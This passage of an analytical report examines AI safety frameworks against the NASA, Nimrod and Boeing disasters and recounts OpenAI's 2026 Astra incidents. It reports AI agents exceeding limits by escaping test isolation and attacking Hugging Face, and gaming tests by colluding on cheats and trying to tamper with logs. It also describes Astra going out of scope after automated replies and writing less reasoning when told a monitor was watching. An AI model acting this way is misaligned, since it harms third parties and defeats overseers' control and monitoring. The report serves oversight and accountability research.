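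Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The security company Irregular found some evidence that the model lacked this autonomy: it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI wrote that the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours.

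OpenAI therefore applied two standards of proof to one model. It used a cautious standard for hacking ability, which it treated as present because it could not rule it out, and a lenient one for autonomy, which it treated as absent because it had no evidence of it. The hacking decision triggered safeguards that OpenAI had spent months preparing, while the autonomy decision avoided a requirement it could not yet meet. OpenAI conceded that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for the report on internal deployment.

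OpenAI was open about most of this, and outsiders could challenge its reading of the rule because it had published that reading. The gap may have done no harm. OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had a low tendency towards misalignment, and Apollo found low but not zero rates of covert deception. OpenAI may also be right about what it meant in April 2025, but it first explained that meaning in the system card of the first model to which the rule could apply. It could have changed the framework before the release instead.

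No official ruling on the February release had become public by early December 2026. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan at the time that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Critics returned to the issue after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the founder of the Midas Project argued that a model able to attack another company for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The models in that attack were newer and stronger than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

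California opened a formal investigation into the July attack, and the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. In November the state sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The allegations concern the July attack and similar incidents, and no court has yet tested them. OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework in August, as Constantin reported.

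### Drift or learning?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift as NASA. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Commercial or political pressure shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution. People treat past success as evidence of safety. The ordinary division of labour stops warnings from reaching those who could act on them, and overseers grow too close to the people they oversee. They find all four mechanisms in AI companies, and add that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift, because the drift happens inside the procedures.

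Barkett and colleagues' historical cases are more convincing than their evidence about AI. They write that the burden of proof in AI has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018. Those works are about the dangers of a race to build advanced AI and were written too early to cover how today's companies decide on a release. OpenAI's treatment of autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex would have been better evidence. They also describe independent oversight of AI as eroding, but they call AI governance "embryonic", which implies that there was little oversight to erode. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

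The main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of frameworks fit the idea of drift but also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and "consistency is not proof". The paper suggests a partial test. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitive events if they are drifting. A researcher could classify every change in the published frameworks and compare the dates.

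Such a study would be worth doing, but its results would be hard to interpret. In AI, a rival's release and a new safety finding can easily fall in the same week, so most revisions will follow both. The companies' stated reasons help only a little. OpenAI's clause on rivals and Anthropic's February 2026 change both refer openly to competition, which would count as drift. But if pausing alone really does little to reduce the danger, a company that stops promising to do so has learned something true. Comparing framework versions would also miss how OpenAI interprets its cybersecurity rule, because the company explained that in a system card.

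A framework that never changed would be a bad sign in a field that moves this fast, and some early rules were wrong. Anthropic once required its tests to give warning across a sixfold scale-up of a model, which nobody knew how to do, so keeping that rule would have protected no one. By August 2026 Anthropic had changed two more thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It listed the changes at the front of its Risk Report, where readers could compare the new thresholds with the old ones.

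An organisation can repeatedly loosen its rules while acting in good faith. People notice when a rule is too strict, because it holds up their work, and they argue for a change. They usually discover that a rule is too lax only after an accident. An organisation that honestly corrects every error it notices will therefore tend to loosen its rules in years without accidents. The shuttle's history fits this pattern, since most of the large reductions in risk came after the two disasters.

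Companies sometimes look for lax rules before an accident. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework without waiting for a catastrophe, and OpenAI acted on suspicion alone when it applied its High safeguards against hacking.

Timing is probably the most useful clue. A company that relaxes a rule when no model is close to it gains nothing immediately, and outsiders have time to object. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before the standard took effect, and OpenAI explained its cybersecurity rule on the day it released the model in question. Either decision may have been correct, but each company made it when complying would have been most burdensome. Mulloy also signed his waivers one at a time, each for a flight that was about to launch.

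## Why findings and objections fail to stop a decision

The director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center heard about the Thiokol engineers' concerns before Challenger's launch, but the officials who gave the final go-ahead did not. Large organisations lose findings for ordinary reasons: a summary leaves out the doubts, a reviewer needs the project's goodwill, nobody has to resolve logged recommendations, or the person who objects has no right to an answer.

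### Which heat tiles mattered

In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck gave NASA a probabilistic risk assessment of the roughly 25,000 tiles that shielded the shuttle orbiter from the heat of re-entry. They modelled one kind of accident as a series of steps. A tile comes off because debris hits it or its bond fails, and its neighbours may follow. Hot gas then burns through the aluminium skin and destroys something the orbiter needs to get home. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck divided the surface into zones whose tiles had roughly the same probability at each step, then multiplied those probabilities for each zone.

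They estimated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 flights. This is the study that traced 85% of the tile risk to 15% of the tiles. Some of the most critical tiles were in relatively cool places, because they covered vital equipment or lay in the path of debris. An average tile in the critical group carried about 32 times the risk of an average tile outside it:

(0.85 ÷ 0.15) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 32

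Suppose an inspection halves the risk from each tile it covers. Inspecting the critical 15% of tiles would then remove 42.5% of the total risk, while inspecting a random 15% would remove only 7.5%.

NASA used the ranking to set priorities for inspection. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck also recommended strengthening the insulation on the external tank and boosters, since pieces of it could strike the most critical tiles. The staff who maintained the tiles could act on the ranking themselves, but the tank belonged to a different NASA centre and contractor, and it was still shedding foam when Columbia launched in 2003. The foam hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, which the study did not cover, so the ranking could not have saved Columbia, though better insulation might have.

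### The pictures NASA did not take

While Columbia was in orbit, Boeing engineers estimated the foam damage with a program called Crater, which they had calibrated on small pieces of debris. One of their slides had a heading suggesting that the test data gave a cautious estimate, but its last line put the foam at about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size of the 3-cubic-inch test pieces. On 24 January, someone who had heard the engineers' briefing gave the mission's managers a short oral summary. He reported no danger to the flight and left out most of the uncertainty.

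The engineers knew how weak their estimate was and wanted the military to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images. The Defense Department was starting to respond to one of them when Linda Ham, who chaired the management team, cancelled it on 22 January. She had asked other managers who had a requirement for the pictures and found nobody, but she had not asked the team analysing the damage.

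NASA had not given that team the formal status that its own rules provided for, and the team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, had made his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. Managers therefore took it as a wish rather than a requirement. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

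Pictures might not have shown the hole clearly. But the board had NASA study what it could have done if it had known about the damage early, and concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible.

### A safety case with most of its hazards unresolved

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod two years earlier.

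Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review of 2009, found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a note that further work was needed. The company presented the work as complete at the handover meeting in 2004 and did not disclose how much was unresolved. The ministry's project team accepted it, and the Nimrods continued to fly.

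The ministry's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, supported the sign-off although its staff had not read BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave thought that nearly everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

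An open item in a hazard log is useful if somebody has to close it before the next flight. Nobody at the ministry had set that condition, so the log recorded the danger but had no effect on the aircraft. AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. Google DeepMind's framework relies on safety cases and OpenAI is working towards them, but a safety case can list a weakness as a subject for future research while the company releases the model on schedule.

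### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees are on the company's payroll but also owe a duty to the FAA. Barkett and colleagues describe how these employees carried out much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

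Both crashes began when software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to this kind of fault in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

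FAA staff also struggled to get their objections acted on. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers, for instance over how well the rudder cables were protected from debris if an engine broke apart.

Delegation can be reasonable. The FAA has used it for decades, during which flying became far safer, and the people who build an aircraft know it best. But it depends on the authorised employees passing on bad news, and Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new software. Barkett and colleagues see the same self-certification in AI. In one respect the comparison understates the problem at AI companies, because a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA at least had a legal duty to someone other than Boeing, while an adviser inside an AI company usually answers only to the employer.

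### Who decides to release an AI model

The three companies' frameworks divide the work as follows:

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare the Risk Report, with outside review in some cases | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; it and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a case that relies heavily on rivals' risks |
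| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The board, including its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | The framework does not specify |

In each company, the advisers can recommend against a release but cannot prevent it. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows leadership to decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so the group cannot hold up a release by failing to reach a view. This puts responsibility on someone the board can dismiss, but it also means that an objection can affect the decision only if the chief executive accepts it or a director takes it up.

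OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. Under an October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, it can require safeguards, including halting a release. Outsiders do not know how it has used this power. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask whether the company or its board had ever rejected the committee's recommendations and when the committee had learned of the July break-ins, but one senator cannot compel the company to answer.

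OpenAI has described a less dangerous case in which an objection failed to stop a launch. Before it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the model's scores were good and trial users liked it. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later admitted that the launch was a mistake. Unlike the scores, the testers' unease had no established place in the decision. Columbia's engineers had a similar problem when they wanted photographs but could not show that these were a requirement. OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour even when the scores looked good.

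### What outside evaluators may see, publish and block

An external evaluator is outside the company's chain of command but needs the company's permission for access. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, not a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it leaves release decisions to them. It can still publish awkward findings. On 4 August 2026, it revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during the institute's tests. US congressman Greg Casar cited this finding in a letter to OpenAI.

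METR, a non-profit, has even less formal standing. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before METR published it in August 2025. A year later, OpenAI invited METR to examine the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices and received more than 1,000 complete records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the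 conclusions.

OpenAI also set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to fix the problem. Blumenthal points out that other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI's agents, spread over several weeks. METR's task was to explain one attack, so it was not careless to miss these posts, but a reader who took its report as an audit of the company would have had too narrow a picture.

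METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its dependence on the company is subtler than QinetiQ's was on the ministry. METR admits in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission makes the report more trustworthy, but it also shows that an evaluator who can be shut out next time has a reason to soften the wording, even if nobody asks for it.

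On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR can examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise. Safety researchers told NPR the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

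Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest of the engagements whose length is public, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that it declined.

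These rights are much better than those METR had in 2025, when the company approved the whole text. They also let evaluators look at training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo supplies such evaluators, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the incident did happen during internal testing. Even with these rights, an assessor who finds something alarming can inform OpenAI's decision and perhaps embarrass the company, but cannot stop the release.

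### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company relies on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. The company did not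 disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that the investigation had no precedent, that the company was still developing its policies as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they then stood.

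The other two cases have less to do with METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that he removed sensitive details from what he shared and that board members and senior executives knew of the work. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

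The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal contradict each other less than they seem to. He could have broken a rule about confidential information while talking to METR, and OpenAI could sincerely regard this as a matter of trust, not safety. Or he could have done what his job required under unfinished rules. Deciding between these possibilities would require the policy, the messages and the investigation's findings, none of which OpenAI has published. Wang's account, if accurate, describes a mistake by the company's IT staff more than a dispute about safety.

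The effect on their former colleagues depends less on which account is true. An employee who has seen METR's main contact escorted from the building, with no published reason, may well tell the next evaluator as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. They also feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR about six weeks later.

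### Objections that changed the outcome

METR objected successfully while drafting its Hugging Face report. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July. After METR's first draft questioned how the company had put together the data, OpenAI invited the team back for two days in early August. The second draft pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a broader set and two more days. METR thought this greatly strengthened the report. METR had no power to demand more data or time, but it had the right to describe the limits of its work, and a published complaint about missing data would have been awkward for OpenAI.

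In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and recommended against releasing it, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic changed the training and released a later version in which it judged the problem to be largely fixed. Because the advice came during development, Anthropic could follow it without cancelling a launch. The case is therefore a weaker test of the company's restraint than the same advice just before launch would have been, but it is a good argument for consulting evaluators early.

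Internal findings can stop a release too. OpenAI's own alignment tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, at a real commercial cost. These cases suggest that objections succeed more often when they come early or when the company's own rules require decision-makers to consider the result. But nobody can calculate a success rate from them, because companies have little reason to publicise objections they overrule.

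### What outsiders cannot see

The public knows about Rocha's unsent email and BAE Systems' open hazards because official investigators obtained the documents and published what they found. The House committee could also read Boeing's internal survey. But outsiders mostly see AI companies' final assessments. They cannot tell how often OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has recommended against a release, whether Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have disagreed, or what Google DeepMind's councils asked for before they accepted a safety case.

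In August, Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of its security incidents. He called the company's answer of 31 August "insufficient" because it did not include them. He noted that OpenAI had instead referred him to its own presentation and blog post and to the assessments by METR and Redwood. METR had examined only part of the episode, within dates that OpenAI chose, and had not checked the company's account of what happened.

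## A framework under strain: OpenAI's Astra models in 2026

Between May and November 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company, one of its models reached a Critical threshold for the first time, and OpenAI called off a release. OpenAI published long accounts of most of these events, so outsiders can compare its framework with its conduct almost week by week. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and outsiders checked only part of what happened. METR examined some of the July attack, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model that OpenAI released in September.

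### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI was working under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covered even agents used only inside the company if they were substantially more capable than earlier ones. Models with High hacking ability, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, needed strong security during development and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

OpenAI measured hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, and without the filters that OpenAI applies to customers' use. They could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and many environments shared it. OpenAI's August technical report describes how agents had been misusing this service since the spring.

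On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the service asking for a file it could not find. Other agents discovered such notes and began exchanging messages. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 26 June agents taking the hacking test gained administrator control of the service. The next day a security alert led on-call staff to the test, but they advised there was no need to stop it.

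The agents' heavy use brought the service down on 4 July. Investigators then found the takeover, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Early the next day agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find answers to the exercises. They copied internal data and four private code repositories.

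Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack with their own tests until 20 July, after a further alert. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated and said its own security team had discovered the activity, but did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The statement was explicitly preliminary, and OpenAI covered both alerts in the August report, where it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But someone who read only the July account would have thought the company caught the problem at the first sign.

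OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages between agents. The exercises clearly mattered. Of the 898, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. But OpenAI's own data makes the event look less exceptional. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model involved.

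METR counted about 1,200 agents using the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had a way of cheating that worked across the exercises. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI says none of the tampering it found changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

The attack also raises a question about OpenAI's ratings of the models. Under the framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that the agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments". Yet in September it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so the research prototype that did most of the attacking never had that rating.

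OpenAI could answer that the threshold describes what one model can do, whereas here many agents pooled their discoveries and used passwords that people had left exposed online. OpenAI also shut the prototype down, which is more than a Critical rating would have required, but only after the attack.

### What stopped, and for how long

In response to the attack, which it had traced to its own tests, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, along with some of its main training. The framework's own trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert judgement and tests run over the previous few days.

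The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 document contained no such standard, and its detailed examples of safeguards were for High models. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet a set of stricter controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development", as its framework required, but the framework requires a halt for a Critical model.

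OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The duty to halt applies once a model has reached the threshold, and on 7 August the company had only failed to rule this out. For models that may be approaching it, the framework calls for extreme caution and extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI immediately added some. The duty also ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the announcement listed several, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and restricted access to networks and tools.

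But a list of controls is a standard only if it specifies how good each control must be. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, so the work was still under way. OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. In mid-August it was still promising that update, and two weeks later it applied the threshold in its 2025 wording.

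| Activity | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after OpenAI discovered the attack | One by one; a limited route for executing code returned "fairly quickly" |
| Training by reward on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | After the attack | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
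| The research prototype | By 25 July | Never; OpenAI deactivated it |
| The largest planned training run | After the attack | 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of the new controls | 7 August | In stages; many workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | No date given | Still on hold on 1 September |

If the pause in the largest run began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its tests, it lasted 39 days. OpenAI says it restarted this run only after new safety and security requirements were in place. It is less clear whether they were in place when other training resumed after the two-week pause. That training was on a smaller scale and under stricter controls, but OpenAI was still moving other work to more secure environments.

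These are the company's own statements, and even if they are accurate, the safeguards may still be insufficient. OpenAI had also fixed the faults it knew about before restarting the hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents found another way out within about a day.

### The new monitoring

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and many of its frontier training runs, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. By 18 August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of the model with tools.

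Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

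That default is the most important part of the change. On 27 June the on-call staff traced a real alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, uncertainty counts in favour of stopping, and the people who want to continue must show that nothing is wrong. On the night before Challenger's launch, the burden was reversed, and the Thiokol engineers had to show that launching was unsafe.

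OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. The company also calculated that the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the agents in July wrote openly in their reasoning about how they meant to deceive the scoring system. Astra writes down less of its reasoning, so it would be harder to catch.

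### The Critical rating and the release

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen that test's material during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it broke into both.

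OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, because the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and the examples OpenAI published covered only a few. In February it had interpreted an ambiguity about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy in a way that avoided a requirement it could not yet meet. This time it chose the stricter interpretation, and the rating brought unwelcome attention. Fortune (2026) discussed the news in the context of the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had played no part.

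The framework requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development and at release. OpenAI considered both the risk that someone would use Astra for an attack and the risk that Astra would attack without being asked. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more firmly, filtered its use and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

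Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test made up of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker tries more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be:

1 − 0.915^10 = 0.59

The figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI had designed the test to be hard. But it shows why the case for release also had to rest on the other layers, such as the filters and the restrictions on who could use the strongest abilities.

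OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the company first said it could not rule out Critical ability.

### What the tests showed about Astra's behaviour

OpenAI's main evidence that Astra would not attack on its own initiative was a comparison with Sol. The company added a decoy to the hardest ExploitGym exercises, a nearby system that an agent could break into to steal the answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, where a second model refused permission for an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra did look for a way around ordinary warnings or access restrictions in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

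The UK AI Security Institute tested for a similar danger and got a different result. In about 12% of the institute's simulated hacking contests, Astra attacked targets outside the contest. In runs chosen because they were more likely to bring out this behaviour, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, but still often went out of scope. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, which in some cases it had recognised as automated.

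Explicitly forbidding internet access almost eliminated the attacks. This supports OpenAI's view that Astra respects a clear restriction, but the July agents had also used routes that nobody had thought to forbid. Astra may have attacked only because it believed the setting was a simulation. However, the institute noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits in earlier incidents. The institute also found no sign that Astra sabotaged safety research without prompting.

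OpenAI published these findings in the system card and released the model while the institute's follow-up experiments were still running. Its own decoy test had covered two planted services in one kind of exercise, so a score of zero on it is weak evidence about the institute's setting, where the tempting targets were elsewhere on the internet. The company acknowledges this limitation. At launch, the corresponding passage of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said only that Astra was better aligned than Sol. On 9 September, the company amended the same passage in the card to point to the limits of its evidence, and expanded its account of those limits elsewhere.

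Astra's written reasoning had also become a poorer guide to its conduct. Researchers asked models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of moderate length, Astra complied 61% of the time and Sol 16%. The UK institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. The institute warned that its figure for Astra might be somewhat inflated because the model could have seen the problems in training.

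Researchers told Astra to attack the decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. They did not ask it to hide, but it wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught these attacks, but OpenAI concluded that this monitor would probably not reliably catch deliberate underperformance.

Under the framework, if a High or Critical model proves able to undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards must be robust to that ability. OpenAI responded that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions in its alignment tests, which made it confident enough to release the model. It also found that Astra could not hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so a task that needs such reasoning should still leave traces.

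A decline in monitorability also weakens the alignment evidence that is supposed to compensate for it. Some of the alignment tests rely on reading the model's reasoning, and all of them are less informative if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. OpenAI partly addressed the second problem by excluding simulated coding tasks in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this method cannot exclude cases in which a model suspected a test and did not write it down.

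The comparison with Sol also doesn't address the framework's question. Sol had taken part in the July attack, so a model could behave much better than Sol and still be too dangerous for its level of ability. Transformer read the card as describing a model that had dangerous hacking ability and that researchers could neither understand nor confidently control. OpenAI judged that better alignment, restricted access and broad monitoring together reduced the risk enough. The test results don't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows whether the zero in OpenAI's decoy test or the 12% in the institute's simulation is closer to how Astra behaves in ordinary use.

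### A release called off, and more incidents

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

The April 2025 framework lists evidence of good alignment among the possible safeguards but sets no minimum score. In August, however, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use of Astra models. OpenAI therefore probably shelved GPT-6.1 more because of the rules it adopted after the attack than because of its earlier framework. Shelving the model was easier because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, but OpenAI still gave up a planned release for a safety reason, which critics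 of these frameworks had doubted a company would do.

More incidents came to light in the autumn. Information Age reported that an agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. In late July, OpenAI had written that it had found nothing else comparable in severity or scale to the Hugging Face attack. That may still have been true, since Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor, though he also called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay could mean that OpenAI was slow to find old incidents in its records or slow to report them.

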